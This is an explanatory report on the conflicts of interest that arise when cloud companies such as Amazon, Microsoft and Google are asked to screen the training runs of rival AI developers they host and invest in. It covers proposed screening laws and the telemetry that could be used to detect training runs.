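# Conflicts of interest when cloud companies screen the training runs of rival AI developers

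## Which cloud companies host AI developers they compete with?

Cloud companies own data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Most developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), rent a large part of their computing power from them. The three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build their own AI models, and each owns shares in at least one developer that rents from it.

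Governments and researchers have proposed requiring cloud companies to check who uses their machines to train powerful AI. A cloud company would have to identify its customers, watch for certain kinds of work, and report or refuse some of it. Several of those customers are also its competitors.

### What a training run needs

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by feeding it huge quantities of text and other data, measuring how wrong its outputs are, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. For a frontier model (one near the limit of what anyone can currently build), a run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips split the work and constantly exchange results, so most of them need to be close together on a very fast network, with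 enough electricity to power them all. Companies now measure the power capacity of these sites in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

AI developers use the same chips for pre-training (building a new model from scratch), fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a task) and inference (running the finished model for its users). Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) uses this division, which is the usual one. Pre-training makes the heaviest demands, and "training run" usually refers to it. But a developer with popular products needs chips for inference at the same time, and the supply is limited. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that demand for Anthropic's coding tool strained the company's capacity, and that Anthropic began charging its heaviest business users more.

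AI developers rent computing power (or "compute"), despite its importance to them, mostly because owning it costs so much. Microsoft reported in its accounts to June 2026 that its servers, network equipment and software had cost $216 billion, up from $133 billion a year earlier, and its buildings another $183 billion. That equipment serves all of Microsoft's businesses, so no AI developer would need to match it. But the money Anthropic took in from its stock market listing in November 2026 and the accompanying private share sale, about $118 billion by its own figures (Anthropic, 2026), would cover only a little over half the cost of the equipment and software, with nothing left for buildings. Renting is also faster, since a new data centre needs land, a grid connection and a place in the queue for chips.

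Hyperscalers are companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Here the term chiefly means Amazon, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that AWS had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Together they had 61 percent of a market worth $168 billion that quarter. Alibaba and Oracle came next, with about 4 percent each.

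These shares cover all the cloud services that businesses rent, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so they are only a rough guide to who hosts AI training. An older estimate, which Copenhagen Economics cites in a footnote, gives the same three companies about 75 percent of the public cloud and perhaps 96 percent of new AI projects on it. The second figure is specific to AI, but it counts projects of all kinds, including ones like an insurer's chatbot. Good public figures for frontier training alone don't seem to exist.

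### Who hosts whom, and who owns part of whom

Here, a rival developer is an AI developer that rents computing power from a company that owns or funds a competing lab. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had cloud deals with all three hyperscalers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), so both were rival developers at all three companies.

The oldest of these ties, between Microsoft and OpenAI, has loosened. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and normally gets its products first, but OpenAI may now sell all of them through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and a capped share of its revenue until 2030. Microsoft also calls itself a "major shareholder" and accounts for its stake as an equity-method investment, the standard treatment for a holding that gives influence but not control.

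Microsoft now also develops its own models. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) presents MAI-1 preview as the first foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that the company trained entirely in-house. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In November 2025 it committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A year later Microsoft was among the buyers in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

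Google sells Gemini, one of the leading families of models, to many of the same business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude. Google also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, which cites Anthropic's final prospectus. Anthropic has contracted with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to a funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean investment fund. OpenAI is also a customer, and had a deal with Google Cloud by April 2026, according to Foley (2026), *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

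Amazon develops its own models, called Nova, and has invested in both of the big independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. It owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, a stake that Lichtenberg values at about $161 billion at the listing price and for which Amazon had paid roughly $18 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing limits how much it can convert. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion subject to certain conditions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI in turn expanded its contract with AWS and committed to using about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

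| Cloud company | Its own models | Rival developers it has cloud deals with | Its stakes in those developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | "Major shareholder" in OpenAI; non-voting shares in Anthropic |
| Google (Google Cloud) | Gemini | Anthropic, OpenAI | 13.4% of Anthropic, non-voting |
| Amazon (AWS) | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | 14.6% of Anthropic, non-voting; $50 billion investment in OpenAI agreed in February 2026, part of it conditional |

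The hyperscalers are also shops. Many businesses buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Such sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, by the prospectus figures that Lichtenberg gives. In the same document Anthropic told investors that these three partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It's unusual to find the problem stated so bluntly by one of the parties to it. (A prospectus is a place where companies list everything that might go wrong, so the wording shouldn't count as proof that anything has.)

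Amazon and Google can't direct Anthropic through their shares, which the table lists as non-voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which the company applied to list its shares, describes a structure in which the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. The non-voting shares belong mainly to business partners, and they generally gain a vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. But even without control, a cloud company has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from the result of its screening, as it would with a holding worth $161 billion.

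The more serious gap in this map is that it doesn't show which cloud deals involve training. A duty to screen training runs matters only at the site where a run takes place, and companies rarely announce that. Amazon is the clearest case, since Anthropic calls it "our primary cloud provider and training partner". Anthropic also says that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips, so some training probably takes place on Google's hardware too. OpenAI's expanded contract with AWS is less clear. The two companies tied the new capacity to products that AWS customers will use and to "other advanced workloads", which may or may not include training. The announcements also don't show how much of Anthropic's Azure commitment is for training. Some of the six pairings in the table may therefore involve only the competitor's chatbot traffic and none of its training runs.

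### Where else a developer could go

The conflict would matter much less if developers could easily take their training runs to a company with no AI models of its own. They appear to have plenty of choice. Copenhagen Economics found more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, falling prices, and several newcomers that had more than doubled their revenue in a year. It concluded that the market was increasingly competitive and that regulation might be premature.

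AWS commissioned that study, though the consultants say that the findings are their own. They took their count of providers from a 2024 industry guide, and they concede in a footnote that they can't determine whether all of these providers offer services that a buyer could substitute for one another. They add that competition in pre-training may differ from competition in inference, and that establishing this would take further research. Much of their optimism depends on demand moving towards fine-tuning and inference, which smaller providers can handle. The study is decent evidence that an ordinary business can find another provider, but it has very little bearing on a lab that needs tens of thousands of chips on one network within months.

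A lab like that has few providers to choose from. The specialist providers, known in the industry as neoclouds, rent out AI chips and not much else. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had 2 percent of the cloud market in the Synergy figures. That understates its importance in AI, because nearly all of its business is AI, but it is still much smaller than AWS. Oracle, with 4 percent, is a more substantial option and isn't known for a frontier model of its own, but it is OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a project to build more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. A competitor of OpenAI that moved to Oracle would still be renting from a company with an interest in a rival's success, though a weaker interest than its previous provider had.

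When Anthropic, one of the richest AI developers in the world, needed more capacity in 2026, it looked beyond the three hyperscalers and added a fourth rival, SpaceX, as a supplier. SpaceX had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier that year, and with it the Grok models, which compete directly with Claude. According to the investment firm InterCapital, the contract is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

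A developer can also build its own data centers. The servers are relatively easy to buy. Copenhagen Economics counted 48 manufacturers that, in May 2025, were putting Nvidia's AI chips into machines for customers' own premises. Getting enough power, buildings and chips takes years and tens of billions of dollars. Stargate suggests that the best-funded labs can do this with partners. Smaller developers almost certainly can't, and even OpenAI has kept renting more capacity in the meantime.

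Moving to another cloud is also technically difficult. Amazon and Google steer their largest customers towards chips of their own design, and engineers who have tuned a training run for Trainium or TPUs have to rework the software before it will run well on the Nvidia chips that most neoclouds rent out. Anthropic supports all three types and presents this as a source of resilience. That seems right, since a developer that can shift work between providers is in a much better position than one that can't, even if every provider is a competitor. But this spreads the dependence across several providers, and at frontier scale only Google and a few others with their own data centres have come close to ending it.

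The cloud companies also have a large financial stake in the developers they host. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its total and more than it made from Xbox. A cloud company that screens a rival's training run may therefore profit if the run is delayed, because its own models gain time to catch up or pull ahead. It may also profit from approving a run it should stop, because the developer pays it for computing and it owns part of the developer.

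## What screening duties have been proposed or imposed?

No US law appears to require cloud companies to check who is training a frontier model on their chips, or to report it. Researchers, officials and legislators have been drafting such duties since 2023, and Microsoft has publicly asked for one at least twice. The drafts would give providers very different amounts of power over competitors, depending mostly on which customers a duty covers, what triggers a report, and whether the provider or the government decides to cut off a customer.

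### The idea borrowed from banking

Banks have to verify who their customers are and find out who really controls each account, a process called know-your-customer (KYC). They also have to report suspicious payments to the authorities. In its May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, Microsoft suggested extending KYC to AI. Any cloud provider or model developer that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was.

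*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the idea into a scheme for the United States. It would apply mainly to cloud companies and cover any customer, American or foreign, whose use of computing power passed a threshold. Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total calculations, which a provider can estimate from the chip-hours billed. The US government adopted a figure of 10²⁶ calculations in October 2023. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that time, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so reaching 10²⁶ takes about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim want the government to revise the threshold regularly because training methods keep getting more efficient.

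Once a customer passed the threshold, the provider would verify its identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report to the Commerce Department any customer that matched a government-written "high-risk" profile. The government could also require the provider to deny access to particular customers. Because officials would decide what counts as suspicious and whom to refuse, a self-interested provider would have less discretion than under a duty to report whatever it finds worrying.

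Egan and Heim prefer screening to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because cloud access is easy to reverse. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a provider can shut off a remote user at any moment. This is an advantage over export controls, though a provider could cut off a competitor just as easily.

A customer could try to evade the threshold by splitting a training run between several clouds. Egan and Heim propose that providers work together to address this, and they ask the government to publish guidance on what information providers may share under antitrust law. Because the market is so concentrated, that could mean Amazon, Google and Microsoft telling each other how much computing Anthropic and OpenAI use.

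*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and described four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft or attack. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their activity matches what they have told regulators. As an enforcer, it restricts customers who break the rules, for example by refusing to run a model whose developer lacks a required licence. Reporting to the authorities is a separate task that can draw on information from any of these roles.

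Cloud companies already secure their data centres, and their billing systems hold much of the information that a record keeper would need. Acting as verifier or enforcer would be a much bigger addition to their work. A conflict of interest could also do the most harm in these two roles, because the provider would investigate its rival as verifier and could stop the rival's work as enforcer.

The argument for giving providers these jobs anyway is that regulators otherwise depend on AI companies' self-reports, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable. They point out that governments often enlist private firms this way. Airlines, for instance, check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them. The comparison is only partly fair, because airlines don't compete with the passengers they screen.

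In a footnote, Heim and colleagues mention antitrust inquiries into the ties between cloud companies and AI labs. They expect their own proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to the few providers with large AI infrastructure, and only to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This is a good argument that screening wouldn't burden the cloud market as a whole, but it doesn't ease the concern about conflicts of interest, because the few customers with workloads that large are the ones that compete with the providers' own labs.

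### What governments tried

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required US developers of the most powerful models to report on their own training to the federal government, and cloud companies to report only on foreign customers. This avoided most of the conflicts of interest that arise when cloud companies screen rivals' training runs.

The Commerce Department proposed rules for the cloud companies in January 2024. The rules covered US firms that rent out computing infrastructure, along with foreign resellers of their services. Each firm would run a customer identification programme, find out which customers were foreign, and verify the identity of those customers and their owners. If it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it had 15 days to report to the department. The order set an interim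 threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ a second. (At full speed such a cluster would reach the threshold in under 12 days.)

The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of calculations, the expected start and end dates of the training run, and details of the training method, the chips and the customer's security practices. Most of this information would be valuable to a competitor. The department could order providers to refuse or limit accounts from particular foreign customers or countries, but providers would get no general power to turn customers away.

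President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks are also based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalised either requirement.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which passed both houses of the state legislature in August 2024, would have imposed screening duties that covered American customers. It applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ calculations a second, whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", broadly one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat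 the assessment before each later use on that scale, keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's computing promptly, though the bill left open when to use it.

Earlier versions of the bill also had a fair-access clause that would have required operators to publish a uniform price schedule for their clusters and barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Lawmakers seem to have dropped it in the last round of amendments. It's a pity, since this was a rare attempt to pair a screening duty with some protection for the customer. The price schedule would have been awkward in practice, though, because frontier labs negotiate contracts worth billions of dollars instead of buying computing at list prices, and the provider's investment is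 often part of the deal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, not that it imposed duties on cluster operators.

The federal government returned to the subject in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export control usually called the diffusion rule. It required licences for advanced AI chips in most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. For the first time, it also controlled the export of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful unpublished models. This affected cloud companies because a provider that trained such a model for a foreign customer might be helping to export the weights. Under the accompanying guidance, providers were to treat some foreign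 training jobs as a warning sign. If the export needed a licence and the customer had none, the provider would have had to refuse the job.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. At the same time, it issued a narrower warning that a provider may need a licence to help train a model for a customer headquartered in China or certain other countries if it knows the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is probably the closest thing US providers now have to a duty to screen training runs.

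### Remote access to chips

All of these efforts ran into a gap in US export law. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have understood that renting out computing power isn't an export. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may therefore be able to rent the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. The Senate sponsors complained in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, "has no authority to require a license" in such cases.

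The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use of chips if it found that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't itself tell providers whom to screen. But if the government extended the controls, a provider would have to know enough about its foreign customers to tell which ones needed a licence, and turn away any that needed one but didn't have it. Access to a controlled chip would trigger the requirement, whether the customer wanted it for a huge training run or for a chatbot.

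The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

Export rules of this sort leave little to the provider's judgement, since officials would decide who needs a licence. An American cloud company also usually has a financial reason to accept a Chinese lab, because it loses a customer if it refuses, so it is more likely to check too little than too much.

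### Microsoft's plan of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft published the broadest of these proposals in a white paper, with a blog post by its president, Brad Smith. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith wants Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Under the plan, the government would test the most advanced models before release and could block any it judged too dangerous. Two other parts of the plan concern computing power.

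One proposal is to make wider use of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for providers to identify anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, and to establish who ultimately controls that access. Providers would then monitor whether "subsequent activity indicates compromise, evasion, or serious misuse". Microsoft calls these checks risk-based, meaning that riskier customers get closer scrutiny. It also wants governments to agree on a common minimum for them, including shared triggers for closer checks, monitoring, record keeping and protected sharing of information. KBY Technologies' summary of the proposal, *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, adds that the checks are modelled on anti-money-laundering law and would extend to intermediaries, such as a reseller between the provider and the real user. Microsoft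 says in its blog post that it already runs checks of this kind on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

Press coverage has presented the idea largely as a measure against China. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes it as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by rivals of the United States. In this account, providers would have to report questionable behaviour by customers who develop AI. But as worded, Microsoft's proposal applies to customers based on how much computing power they obtain, regardless of nationality, so it covers Anthropic renting from Azure as well as a Chinese start-up renting through a shell company.

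An identity check would tell Microsoft almost nothing new about a customer like Anthropic, because Microsoft is already its shareholder and supplier. The continuing checks would require much more. To judge whether a customer's activity suggests evasion or misuse, a provider has to observe that activity, decide what is normal for a training run, and act when something departs from it. "Serious misuse" is also a looser test than a profile written by the government, and the provider would presumably be the first to apply it. If the law adopted this wording without tightening it, the hyperscalers would have an official reason to study their competitors' largest projects for as long as those projects lasted.

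The white paper's executive summary notes that compute providers and model developers have "different visibility into risk", and treats this as a reason to give each of them duties. It presents the two mainly as separate kinds of company, though Microsoft is both, and doesn't discuss providers that own or fund AI labs. It also gives no figure for "frontier-scale compute".

The other part is a legal power to restrict computing itself. Microsoft wants legislation to set out in advance a series of increasingly strict measures for AI capabilities that become too consequential to leave to private decisions. The mildest are demands for more information, testing, safeguards and monitoring. Under the stricter ones, governments could restrict access to resources such as computing power, or take stronger public control. The government would hold this power, so Microsoft isn't asking for the right to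 cut off a rival on its own authority. But an order to restrict a developer that rents its chips would normally have to go through the company that owns them, and the officials giving the order might also depend on that company's monitoring for their evidence.

Smith has gone further, writing that lawmakers should consider limiting how much computing power private companies use at the very frontier. In a CNBC interview the same day, Smith said that by 2029 or 2030 "maybe that compute should be in a national lab" instead of at Microsoft, AWS or Anthropic. If the largest training runs moved to a public laboratory, no cloud company would need to screen them, and the conflict of interest would disappear for those runs. But Smith mentioned the idea only in passing, not as a worked-out policy. A limit on private computing is also easier for Microsoft to support than it looks, because its own MAI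 models aren't among the strongest and the limit would probably restrict Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first. Still, Microsoft would lose revenue from renting to some of those companies, and its stake in OpenAI could lose value, so the suggestion is hard to call purely self-serving.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, wrote that Microsoft's push looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's answer is that government testing would apply only at what it calls the "true frontier", and it wants to exempt open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet, as Constantin reports. Smith also asks in a post for rules that don't burden smaller companies or open-weight models below the frontier, according to KBY Technologies.

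That mostly answers the charge for small developers. A start-up adapting an existing model won't come near frontier-scale computing, though it could still face checks if it wanted special access to a high-risk capability. Open-weight models would also face some screening. The News International reports that Smith sees KYC checks on cloud customers as an extra layer of protection for these models, presumably because developers can't control who uses a model after they release it.

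The exemptions do less for small cloud companies. A specialist like CoreWeave rents out enough chips to fall under the duty but has fewer people to carry it out. Microsoft suggests that larger providers share their screening tools with smaller ones. This would save money, but a smaller provider would then screen its customers with a competitor's software. If Microsoft's tools sent data back to Microsoft, a developer that had left Azure to avoid Microsoft might still be subject to its screening at the new provider.

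The exemptions don't help Microsoft's biggest rivals, which the plan is designed to cover. At least one of them, Anthropic, seems relaxed about the plan. Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, responded by welcoming the "broad consensus" on testing, human oversight and federal legislation. Her statement didn't mention the cloud checks, so it can hardly be counted as an endorsement of them. Giella describes OpenAI as more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block models.

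The plan may never become law. President Trump's administration opposes regulating AI, and Trump would probably veto even a bipartisan bill, according to press reports that KBY Technologies relays.

### Which rivals each duty would reach

A duty limited to foreign customers does not cover nearly all of the important rivalries among frontier developers and cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, as are the three hyperscalers that host them. Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, a hyperscaler might have had to verify that Anthropic was American, but it would then have had nothing more to report. The remote access bill has the same limit. Such a rule would still cover some competitors, including Mistral, a French developer that has worked with Microsoft, and they could fairly object that their American competitors were exempt. A duty on everyone who rents frontier-scale computing covers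 all of these developers.

| Proposal | Customers covered | Refusing service | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Anyone above a compute threshold | When the government requires it | Research proposal |
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Foreign customers, then domestic ones at the frontier | Provider acts as enforcer against rule-breakers | Research proposal |
| Commerce Department, January 2024 | Foreign | When the department orders it | Apparently never finalised |
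| California SB 1047, 2024 | Anyone using enough computing to train a covered model | Provider must be able to shut a customer down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Foreign | Required where the customer lacks a needed licence | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign | Required without a licence, once the government extends controls | Passed the House; pending in July 2026 |
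| Microsoft, December 2026 | Anyone obtaining frontier-scale compute | Government could restrict access to computing | Company proposal |

Screening domestic labs can improve safety, but it puts fair competition at risk. A dangerous training run can happen in California as easily as in Shanghai, so a government worried about what frontier models might do has good reason to cover domestic labs, and Heim and colleagues recommend it for that reason. A government that only wants to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries can require screening of foreign customers alone, which avoids most of the conflict of interest. Microsoft's plan is confusing partly because its supporters can defend it as a way to keep chips from foreign adversaries, while its wording follows the broader safety rationale.

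Even a duty to screen "all customers" can leave out a cloud company's own training runs. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, there is no outside customer to check, so the law would require Google to scrutinise Anthropic's training runs but not its own. Egan and Heim thought it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use as well, and left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that an AI company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal. Covering internal use would make the burden more equal, but Google would still be inspecting both itself and a competitor.

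## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's training run?

A cloud provider can see how many chips a training run occupies, when it starts and stops, and roughly how heavily it uses them. It normally can't see the model, the training data or the code. Providers already take most of these usage measurements to bill customers and keep the machines running, so a screening duty would largely reuse them. It would also make customers disclose some things the provider can't measure, such as what they intend to build.

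### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues divide the information a provider might have about a customer into five layers. They drew on privacy policies and on conversations with large and small providers up to early 2024, so some details may have changed.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
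| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Model design, training settings, datasets | No | Unclear |

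The billing records are the hardest to fake, because a customer can't use a chip that the provider hasn't assigned to it. They are also quite detailed. Providers charge for some machines by the second or hour, reserve others for days or months, and meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

Providers collect cluster measurements, called telemetry, to find overheating, network faults and failing machines, and to plan their power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes earlier research which found that training jobs draw power in large synchronised peaks, leaving room for only about 3 percent more servers on the same supply, compared with 21 percent for inference. That research used Microsoft's own Azure fleet, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). At least one large cloud provider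 therefore had an ordinary business reason to study how training differs from inference.

How much a provider can measure inside each machine depends on the rental contract. Usually, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can record how busy each chip is. But some customers rent "bare metal", which means they control all the software on the machine. The provider then has trouble reading the chips' activity, though it still runs the network and can measure power use. A lab that distrusts its provider can therefore limit what the provider measures by renting bare metal, if it has the staff to run the machines itself.

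Code and data are closed to the provider mainly because of how cloud services work and what the contracts promise. Providers' terms generally rule out looking at customer data without permission, unless they need to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. The data still passes through machines that the provider owns, so the customer has to trust it to keep that promise. (Confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep code and data encrypted even from the machine's owner, could reduce the need for trust.)

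Cloud providers already study their customers as part of running their platforms, without a screening law requiring it. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect cluster and machine measurements and use them to understand what customers are running, so that they can improve their services. Providers also use customer records to market new services.

### Telling training from other work

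Workload classification uses technical signals to infer what kind of job a customer is running, without reading the customer's code or data. This is possible because training follows a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes chips drawing high power while they compute, then low power while they exchange results, and repeating this about once a second. Inference is much less regular because it depends on when users send requests and how long those requests are.

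Training also keeps chips at or near full power for days or months at a stretch, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Heim and colleagues expect a frontier run to show recognisable patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to or from the internet.

They sketch how a provider could turn these signs into a screening procedure:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. This removes nearly all customers from consideration.
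2. On each of those set-ups, it records measurements from jobs whose type it already knows.
3. It uses the recordings to write simple rules, or to train a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories), and tests the result.
4. When a customer asks for one of the listed set-ups, the provider verifies its identity and asks what it plans to run.
5. Once the job is running, the provider compares the classifier's output with the customer's answer. Staff investigate if the two don't match or the classifier is unsure.

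In 2024, the best evidence for the third step came from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which holds measurements from inside the machines for more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data were 95 percent accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model architectures (basic model designs).

They doubt that the result carries over to commercial frontier clusters. The researchers behind such datasets mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and covered only a few kinds and sizes of hardware. Frontier developers also keep changing their methods, so the signs of a training run one year may be out of date the next.

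An error rate of 5 percent can also make most flags false, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs in a year and 20 of them are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. Only 28 percent of the flagged jobs would be frontier training runs. Each false alarm could lead to a mistaken report to a regulator, or to the provider's staff questioning a customer that had done nothing wrong.

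In newer research, Rahman and Tajdari improved on the 95 percent using nine basic readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and could tell whether a job was training 98.2 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Their classifier made no mistakes on undisguised jobs when it had examples from every chip model to learn from. In the example above, a 3 percent rate would reduce the 49 false alarms to about 30, which is still more than the number of real training runs.

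Other researchers have identified training from power measurements alone. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power supply of an entire data centre. Their method caught at least 96 percent of training that the operator wasn't trying to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. If that holds up in practice, a provider could detect a training run at the power meter even if the customer rented bare metal.

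All three studies tested conditions far from those of a real frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, while a frontier run may use tens of thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and fairly small models. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated data, and they warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. Large runs might well be easier to recognise than small ones, since Rahman and Tajdari found that they could identify jobs spread over several chips from the traffic between the chips. But the studies don't establish how often a classifier would make mistakes at a commercial site with a mix of real customers.

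Training and inference may also become harder to separate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may therefore stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces large numbers of answers and then learns from how well they score, so a single job alternates between something like inference and something like ordinary training.

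Detecting that a customer is training AI models reveals little about the best-known rival developers. Anthropic, for example, says publicly that it trains models on Amazon's chips, so Amazon doesn't need a classifier to find that out. A classifier is more useful for unknown customers that hide their purpose. A provider learns more about a known competitor from how large each run is and how it is going.

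### Estimating the size of a run

Compute accounting means estimating how many calculations a customer's job has used. The basic sum multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they achieve on average (their utilisation), and by the running time. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, the sum is:

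60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations

Heim and colleagues pair this same cluster with a total of 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. They don't give the peak speed they used. The run would reach that total in 90 days if each chip had a peak of only about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, or if utilisation were about 21 percent. With the figures in the sum above, it would cross the threshold after 57 days. The gap is unimportant for a rough estimate of a project's size, but it could decide whether a developer had to report a run.

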